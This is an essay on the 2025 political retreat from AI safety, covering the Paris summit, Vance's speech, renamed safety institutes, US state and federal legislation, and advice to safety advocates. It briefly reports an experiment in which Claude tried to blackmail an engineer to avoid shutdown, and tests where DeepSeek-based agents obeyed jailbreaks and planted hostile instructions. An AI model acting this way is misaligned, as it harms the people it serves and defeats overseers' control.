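# The 2025 "vibe shift" against AI safety in politics

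## From the Bletchley summit to the Paris summit, 2023 to February 2025

In early 2025 many commentators said that politics had gone through a "vibe shift" against AI safety. They said governments that had recently treated the dangers of advanced AI as a subject for joint action now cared more about competition, growth and deregulation. Their main evidence was the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, US Vice President J.D. Vance's speech there, and Donald Trump's reversal of Joe Biden's AI policy.

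A vibe shift here means a fast change in what a political or social circle treats as the sensible view. AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI, above all catastrophic misuse (such as help with building a biological weapon) and loss of human control over AI systems. Some politicians also use the term to cover bias and misinformation. Kamala Harris, then vice president, pressed for this wider meaning in November 2023. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, recounts that she called existential threats profound and then turned to threats that were "currently causing harm". The ambiguity mattered later because a politician who attacked "AI safety" might have content moderation in mind, while listeners heard a dismissal of catastrophic risk.

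### Governments take up AI safety, 2023 to 2024

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to notify the federal government and share their safety test results. Harris said at the signing that "technology with global impact requires global action", according to Vote Smart's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*. The order formalized promises that the companies had already made voluntarily. Biden used an order because Congress had not agreed on a law, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey from a venture capital firm, warned that a president could revoke it "at the stroke of a pen".

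Two days after the signing, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China attended and endorsed the closing declaration, as did France and India, which would co-host the Paris summit fifteen months later. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns.

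The declaration bound nobody, but Bletchley left institutions behind. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government reported that it had launched the world's first AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and had commissioned a scientific report on AI risk under Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning. The United States announced an institute of its own the same week. (Both governments changed the names of these bodies in 2025.)

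At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government announced that the signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which abilities it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond to them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave the next summit, in France, as the deadline.

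All of this was voluntary. The main attempt in 2024 to put similar duties into American law was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying it covered only the largest models and ignored dangerous uses of small ones. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who supported the bill, called this explanation disingenuous in *Sad times for AI safety* and suspected that the real reasons were ambition and lobbying.

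*The Past and Future of AI Safety*, written by an opponent of SB 1047 and published by From the New World, argues that a wave of legislators and regulators changed their minds within six months of the bill's introduction and took a more optimistic tone. The votes in Sacramento don't fit that account well, because large majorities in both chambers backed the bill and a single official stopped it. The fight did harden the industry's stance, however. Most large AI companies either opposed the bill or lobbied to weaken it, and its real chance of passing gave them a practical reason to reconsider how loudly they warned of catastrophe.

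### Talk of a vibe shift before Paris

The economist Tyler Cowen had already written in *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), a column carried by The Irish Times, that May 2024 would be remembered as the month the AI safety movement died. He put its peak at March 2023, when prominent researchers signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development. As evidence of its death, in the extract he posted as *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he cited a policy paper from a Senate working group under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, which proposed heavy federal support for AI research and stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Cowen added that the practical work of making AI safer was only beginning. The Seoul commitments were made the same month, so his claim fits the campaign for a pause much better than it fits safety policy as a whole.

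The phrase was in use by October 2024, when Air Street's annual survey described a "massive vibe shift". According to the survey, discussion of existential risk had moved from the fringes to the centre in 2023, then became less prominent in 2024 as companies turned to selling products. A follow-up essay, Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, set out the causes at more length. The essay is undated, but it refers to Mark Zuckerberg's gift to Trump's inaugural fund and to an "incoming administration", so it was written between the November 2024 election and the January inauguration.

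Air Street attributed the quieter debate partly to success. Governments now took the risks seriously, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their strongest models to the British or American institute to be tested for dangerous abilities before release. Some predictions had also failed. AI-generated fakes had not wrecked any major election, and the more alarming laboratory attacks worked only under contrived conditions. Companies also had to raise funds and earn revenue, and as Trump's return became more likely, they presented themselves as champions of American strength and opened their models to military use. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order. Air Street invests in AI companies and disliked strict regulation, but its account is useful because it shows how the argument over extinction could go quiet while the testing it had helped bring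 about continued.

Critics of the movement told a harsher version of the story. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded the Zone* presented SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as cautionary examples of a panic that had provoked its own backlash.

Jeremy Kahn, a journalist at Fortune, applied the phrase to government in his column *AI Policy vibe shift: 'Safety' is out, 'Action' is in* (14 January 2025), which took Britain as its main case. Keir Starmer's government had just published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for using AI to raise growth and productivity, and by Kahn's count only two of its 50 recommendations concerned safety. That was a strikingly small share for the country that had started the AI safety summits, but it is limited evidence of a shift, since a plan for economic opportunity would not be expected to contain safety rules and Britain kept its safety institute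 running. Kahn did identify a change in what ministers wanted to talk about.

His column appeared six days before Trump took office and before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek, so neither the inauguration nor DeepSeek can have started the shift that he and Air Street described.

### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the duty to report large training runs and safety tests. On 23 January he signed a replacement, which made American dominance in AI the stated aim of policy. It required officials to review everything done under the old order, undo anything that hindered that aim, and write an AI action plan within 180 days.

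On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, apparently at a far lower cost, and anyone could download it. When investors reacted about a week later, on 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

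Tech Brew (2025) reported that the episode had turned world leaders' attention further towards competition with China, and that some safety groups had begun to describe their proposals in terms the new administration might accept. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund argued, for instance, that export controls on advanced chips served both safety and innovation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator who regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought R1 was impressive but did not think DeepSeek had caught up with the leading American companies. He expected its shortage of advanced chips to hold it back. He complained that even asking companies to tell the government about their largest training runs now drew the reply that America would lose to China.

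### The Paris summit

Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, chaired the third summit in the series on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French government had dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. It divided the programme into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, as the Bletchley summit had understood it, came under trust in AI. CSIS wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the most significant change was the new name, which shifted the emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI. Macron chose that emphasis months before Trump's election, so it could not have been a response to the new US administration.

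Investment drew much of the attention in Paris. Macron announced €109 billion for French AI, most of it private, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Bengio's report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, received far less attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, complained that it was discussed in a small hotel room away from the main site.

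The Seoul commitments fared better. Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI published safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. According to Mowshowitz, every major Western developer now had one. He reviewed the frameworks closely and liked Microsoft's more than he had expected. In it, the company said it would not deploy a model that could do several days' worth of general human work on its own without adequate safeguards. But he saw nothing that would in practice stop Microsoft's executives from ignoring the document.

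The summit's declaration, in the text that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, lists six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without concentration of the market
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

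The signatories also launched a platform for public interest AI and welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and pledged to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". They named no other risk in the safety passage, leaving out catastrophic harm, weapons and loss of control, which were central to the Bletchley text.

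Some early criticism of the Paris declaration doesn't match its final wording. Mowshowitz, working from a leaked draft, objected that the statement ignored even the previous commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that American pressure had kept out any reference to the United Nations or to AI's environmental impact. The published declaration mentions all three, but it does leave out existential risk, as critics said.

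Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

A spokesman for the prime minister said Britain refused to sign because the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Kahn, in Fortune, thought that Starmer's government feared antagonising Trump, as did Ó hÉigeartaigh. The spokesman described the declaration accurately, since it does not discuss national security at all. The official explanation is also consistent with statements at the time by Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, that Britain would legislate to make companies hand over models for testing. But Britain had signed vague summit texts before, and this time only Britain and the United States refused. Both motives may have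 played a part, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

Concern for safety did not motivate the American refusal either. Mowshowitz thought the text deserved rejection because it neglected catastrophic risk, but he believed that the US delegation had itself pressed for that neglect and then declined to sign because of the language about inclusion.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke at the Grand Palais on 11 February, in what the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* identified as his first foreign address. The transcript, in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), runs to about fifteen minutes. He began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, the theme, as he noted, of an earlier summit. He then made four points, which Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's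 briefing, treated as the administration's programme:

1. American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the partner of choice for other countries.
2. Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias and of use for censorship.
4. AI policy would favour workers, because AI would make people more productive and would never replace them.

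Most of his specific complaints concerned European law. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for its rules on removing content, and the EU's data protection regulation for its costs to small firms. He warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Vance's best-remembered line came in a passage about electricity. After saying that some allies were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, he said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), an Associated Press report that Fortune carried, took its headline from his comparison of AI with the industrial revolution. In his view, overregulation could prevent such a revolution.

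He then said that the loudest demands for rules often came from companies that already led the market, and that when such a company asked for safety regulation, politicians should ask whom it would benefit. This suspicion had some basis in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that would license powerful models, but it was a poor description of 2024. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all fought the relevant bills, in private even more than in public, and that Anthropic's support had been lukewarm. Air Street, which had much less sympathy for regulation, had similarly concluded that the large companies would have backed SB 1047 if they had wanted to use safety rules to hurt their competitors.

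One part of the speech resembled a safety policy. Vance accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool of liberty in the right ones. Many governments came to call this outlook AI security, a narrower framing centred on cyberattacks, weapons and national security. It covers the misuse of AI but mostly leaves out the risk that developers cannot control their own systems.

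Vance rejected precautionary regulation, meaning rules that hold a technology back before anyone has shown that it does harm. He did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, the safety institutes, or the promises that American companies had made in Seoul. Nor did he discuss loss of control, or a terrorist with a capable model. Mowshowitz took the speech as opposition to precautions of any kind, which goes beyond the transcript. Near the end Vance said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", and added that "focus matters". That one sentence in a long speech committed him to nothing, and it left the administration free to keep the testing programme or drop it.

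### First verdicts

Mowshowitz called his account *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He wrote that the earlier summits had been perhaps the most promising route to international coordination on safety, and that this one had coordinated against safety instead. He blamed both the Americans and Macron's wish to raise money for French companies, and he used the phrase "vibe shift" for the mood that Trump and DeepSeek had produced among people in power. Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used milder language, but both called the summit a missed opportunity.

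Kahn now wrote of an "extreme vibe shift", and a participant wrote in ie.foundation's *What a Summit!* that "Le Vibe Shift is here". In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political philosopher Rob Reich described a major turn in governance from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest. DFRLab made the same judgement in the title of its article *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), published as the summit was closing.

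Supporters of deregulation saw the same shift and welcomed it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution and a defence of innovation without prior permission. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the change too. Agreement between such opposed camps is good evidence that the language of governments had changed. But they were all judging a speech, a declaration and a conference programme within days of the event, and apart from Trump's revocation of Biden's order, there was little law or spending to judge yet.

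Mowshowitz thought that the window for federal regulation might already have closed, and that any action would probably follow a new crisis and be taken in haste, without good information. But he did not think the new course was permanent. He expected that politicians would have to face the question again as AI grew more capable, and that they might then change direction "in quite a hurry".

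## How far politics moved in the rest of 2025

Early assessments of the Paris summit treated four claims as one: that leaders had changed how they talked about AI, that governments had changed what they did, that legislators had changed their minds, and that the public had too. Any of these could be true without the others, and by the end of 2025 there was evidence on each.

### What leaders said

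Jakub Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, compared international statements on AI from before and after the supposed shift. Kraus is a journalist who had worked for the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for regulation. His main evidence is the statement on AI that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued at its June 2025 summit in Canada. The statement does not contain the word "safety". The leaders promised to spread AI among small businesses and to meet its demand for energy, and they worried chiefly about strain on power grids and exclusion from the technology. In 2023 the G7 had asked developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to test models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

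Kraus also read the G7's older texts and found that its tone in 2025 had returned to that of 2016 to 2018, when the group wrote about AI mostly with enthusiasm. The caution of 2023 and 2024 was a departure that followed the release of ChatGPT. But in 2018 the leaders had also encouraged industry to deal with safety and misuse, and in 2025 they left both out.

His other comparisons are weaker. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit AI's effects on elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it, but the companies had written it for a year with many elections. In 2025, NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" in exchange for speed. Those are mainly risks of buying equipment badly. NATO had also decided in 2024 to prepare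 the plan, in the same month that it issued an AI strategy warning of misuse.

Kraus did not sample his cases systematically. He lists several counterexamples, including the first AI dialogue between Britain and China, a UN effort to create a scientific panel on AI, and an agreement between the British and Canadian safety institutes. He calls these "increasingly the exception", which may be right, but he has no count to support it. The G7 comparison is stronger evidence because it compares the same governments two years apart, and it is consistent with what happened to the declaration in Paris.

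### What governments did

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That was not quite true, because the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus notes. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected that it was unclear whether anyone else would take on the harms the institute was dropping. Kyle answered that other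 parts of his department already dealt with bias.

The renamed institute kept its work on loss of control. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's May research agenda made alignment and control one of its three priorities, according to a summary by techUK (2025), a trade association. (Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend.) In July the UK government put more than £15 million into an international fund for alignment research, led by the institute. Britain had therefore dropped the broader meaning of AI safety that Harris had argued for in 2023 and kept the concerns of the Bletchley declaration. But the government kept postponing the AI bill that ministers had promised.

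The American institute fared worse at first. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency where staff expected large cuts by late February. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) quoted a former Commerce official who warned that losing the AI safety staff would be a mistake. NIST then sent new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. In *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) cites Wired's reporting that NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in models' outputs.

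On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The tasks listed below his remarks departed less from the institute's earlier work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, but the list did not include loss of control. CAISI would also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies, which is an unusual task for a testing laboratory.

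MacKenzie called this a continuation of the core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. CAISI's work that autumn partly supports his view. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed under Biden to let the institute test their models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reported that CAISI and the British institute had found security problems in both companies' systems, and that the companies made improvements as a result.

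Five days later CAISI published a study comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted to divert them from their task. These are ordinary safety measurements, but Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

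The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains the same mixture. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and it was published on 23 July. In it, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". It told agencies to look for regulations to repeal and to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. But the administration also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and on how to control models. It wanted CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and agencies to hire leading researchers for this work. It also proposed requiring institutions with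 federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation identified six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. Nearly all were recommendations to agencies, and testing American models still required the companies' consent. The administration had given up on binding rules for developers, but the plan suggests it still believed in the risk of catastrophic misuse.

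In Europe, the clearest retreat came when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. But the Act stayed in force, and its first duties for developers of general-purpose models, including safety duties for the most capable ones, took effect in August 2025.

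### Legislators

Adam Thierer, a longstanding opponent of broad AI regulation, used the heading "The AI Vibe Shift" in the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). He compared two Senate hearings. On 16 May 2023, members of the Judiciary Committee and their witnesses discussed new federal regulators, licences for AI developers and compulsory audits. On 8 May 2025, the Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain".

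Sam Altman, who had asked for licensing at the first hearing, told senators at the second that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a new system would be "disastrous". Thierer thinks the change of mood in Washington probably explains part of his reversal.

The two hearings are hard to compare directly, however, because they took place in different committees and control of the Senate passed from Democrats to Republicans between them. Thierer shows that different people were setting the agenda and that Altman had changed his position, but not that individual senators had changed theirs.

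On 25 June, seven weeks after Cruz's hearing, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing that went differently. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army that had escaped human control. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and announced a bill to require this of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

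Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told him not to worry, because companies did such research and published it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Another Republican, Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. He asked whether attention to safety would make America lose the AI race. Clark said it would not, and compared safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, said too much attention to safety "absolutely" could make America lose.

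*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the members' awareness "unthinkable just months ago", but acknowledged that spring 2023 had raised similar hopes. *Congress asks better questions* also described progress, but still found "way too much obsession with 'beat China'". The hearing produced no law, but it showed that members of both parties who wanted to beat China could also fear losing control of AI. One witness proposed a classified programme that would serve both purposes by testing models for loss of control and for use as weapons.

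The largest vote of the year was on preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Cruz's Senate version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. For a time it was unclear whether a state that kept its AI laws would risk losing a share of $500 million or of the whole $42.5 billion programme. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the measure. It was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, among others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

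On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed a weaker version with Cruz and then abandoned the deal. With defeat certain, Cruz voted to remove his own measure, and MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the one senator who voted to keep it. Transformer's count from days earlier is a better guide. It found that six Republican senators had expressed opposition or dissatisfaction and two more were unsure, which was enough to defeat the moratorium given the narrow Republican majority and the opposition of every Democrat.

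Safety advocates benefited from the opposition to the moratorium, though few of the opponents were thinking of catastrophe. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that the Republican dissenters spoke of deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that most Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium, and that parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied against it.

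This left states free to pass their own AI laws, and California and New York did. In September Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. This turned part of what companies had promised in Seoul into California law. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Thierer wanted Congress to block such laws because he thought a state that regulates frontier models regulates commerce far beyond its borders.

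By then Trump had tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, after the Senate had refused to do so by statute. His order of 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband money. Trump singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He also told officials to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and opponents of SB 53 could try to argue that it does this.

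The order did not overturn any state law, since Trump needed the courts or Congress for that. He told his advisers to draft a federal bill, but one that would not override state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. The child safety exception addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

### The public

American opinion on AI held steady while the government changed course. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% of the 5,023 American adults surveyed were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The concerned share had jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT arrived, and was 51% in 2024.

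Pew asked about feelings, and people may be concerned about AI without wanting a law. Gallup asked more directly about policy in a survey of more than 3,000 American adults in April and May 2025. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, including a large majority of Republicans, and 9% chose speed. Because the question combined safety with data security, some respondents may have been thinking of their privacy. Neither survey measured how much AI would affect people's votes.

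Kraus cites Ipsos polling that points towards optimism. Between 2022 and 2024, belief that AI products do more good than harm rose by 10 percent in France and Germany and by 4 percent in the United States. These figures end before the Paris summit, so they cannot show a reaction to it. People can also like AI products and still want rules for the companies that make them.

### Why it happened

Kraus puts Trump's return first among the causes. The United States leads in AI, and in February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so allies had a reason to avoid the subject of AI safety. Many Republicans also took "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April, for example, Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". This view helps explain why American officials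 attacked work on bias and misinformation but kept testing for weapons risks.

Rivalry with China made any delay look risky. This concern predated DeepSeek's R1. In autumn 2024, a commission that advises Congress had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that surpasses human experts. But the June hearing showed that the rivalry could also help safety arguments get heard, since a member who distrusted Chinese models had a reason to ask what any model might do.

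By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and four American developers had won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. Companies also had more to lose from regulation and more money to spend on opposing it. Thierer describes them as adjusting to a new political mood, but Kraus says industry helped create that mood, and his best evidence is from France.

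In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and argued for self-regulation. In the meantime a French company, Mistral, had begun to build them. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister and early ally of Macron, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Trump's return can explain the reversal in Washington and much of its speed elsewhere, but France had changed sides for its own reasons a year before he won the election.

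## What safety advocates were advised to do

Six days after the Paris summit closed, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, told safety advocates in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the methods behind their 2023 successes no longer worked. Leicht thought a hostile US administration was only part of the problem, and that neither more effort nor a new name would solve it.

### Why expert persuasion stopped working

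In 2023, politicians knew they understood little about AI and wanted to be briefed. The independent experts who briefed them could add their own warnings and policies. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak. By Leicht's account, Sunak's meetings with prominent safety advocates led to the Bletchley summit and the British safety institute. By 2025 politicians had learned something about AI, though Leicht thought they overestimated how much, and they no longer waited for an expert to introduce them to the subject.

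Politicians no longer regarded the experts as neutral. An aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and Republicans had come to associate AI safety with Biden. Leicht thought clever framing would not overcome a politician's suspicion that the other party had wanted the same thing a year earlier.

Advocates therefore had to give politicians a reason to put safety ahead of other business, and Leicht thought they had little to offer. People told pollsters that they supported safety rules, but AI safety did not appear when they ranked the issues they cared about. Opponents of safety rules could appeal to growth, less bureaucracy and American supremacy, which voters did care about. Safety also had no party to defend it. Democrats had not campaigned on AI regulation and said little when Vance spoke in Paris, but safety still suffered from its association with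 them.

That left quiet agreement between the parties on measures too minor to fight over, which American commentators call "Secret Congress". This only works for cheap policies, and safety rules could be expensive and slow growth. A Republican who backed them would also seem to oppose deregulation and help China.

Events later in 2025 partly support this diagnosis, since the public opposition that helped defeat the moratorium had little to do with catastrophic risk. But Leicht's claim that politicians had stopped learning from experts looks overstated. At the House hearing in June, members of both parties reacted with alarm to recent evidence, such as the experiment in which Claude attempted blackmail.

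### State bills and other "poisoned wins"

Leicht warned against "poisoned wins", successes that would please funders but do the movement more harm than good. His examples were broad state AI laws, the strictest possible enforcement of the rules that survived in Europe, and alliances with opponents of data centres. If a state law drove three start-ups away, he argued, critics would blame the safety movement and bring the episode up in the next fight. He expected little gain in return, because he doubted that a law in a state such as Texas could affect how the most powerful AI turned out. He suggested that advocates might even publicly distance themselves from such bills.

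*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), made the best argument for supporting the bills already on offer. It answered writers who accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe but opposed the bills meant to prevent one, and used New York's RAISE Act as its example. As it stood in June 2025, the bill applied only to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, but let them choose the precautions. Salib, who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, could imagine a better bill, but nobody was offering one. He expected nothing from Congress under Trump, and thought four years was far too long to wait, because language models had gone from useless curiosities to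 programming at an elite level in the same amount of time.

Salib does not fully answer Leicht's worry about reputation, since a well-drafted law can still be unpopular. But Leicht's advice that advocates save their political capital for a more important fight makes sense only if that fight comes in time.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet were also more optimistic than Leicht about what could be done outside Washington. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, they proposed that Britain and the EU form a bloc for managing AI risk. They also suggested that future summits have one track for frontier AI and another for AI's public benefits. If that failed, they wanted a new forum, and cited the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared civilian nuclear technology and drew attention to nuclear safety by doing so. They had hopes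 for the bloc partly because they read Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration as a defence of the Bletchley approach, which is the most generous explanation available.

Leicht published a sequel, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, a week after his first essay. *Political Strategy*, an index of his essays, summarises its argument that a movement with more varied institutions and ideas could take more chances and would be less vulnerable. A poisoned win would do less damage, because a group that backed an unpopular state bill would not discredit all the others. When Leicht returned to the subject in *The Flood*, he was still dissatisfied that safety advocacy in Washington consisted of a handful of organisations, most of which thought alike about tactics. He feared that an influx of money would provoke opponents if it went to too few organisations.

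### Safety renamed as security

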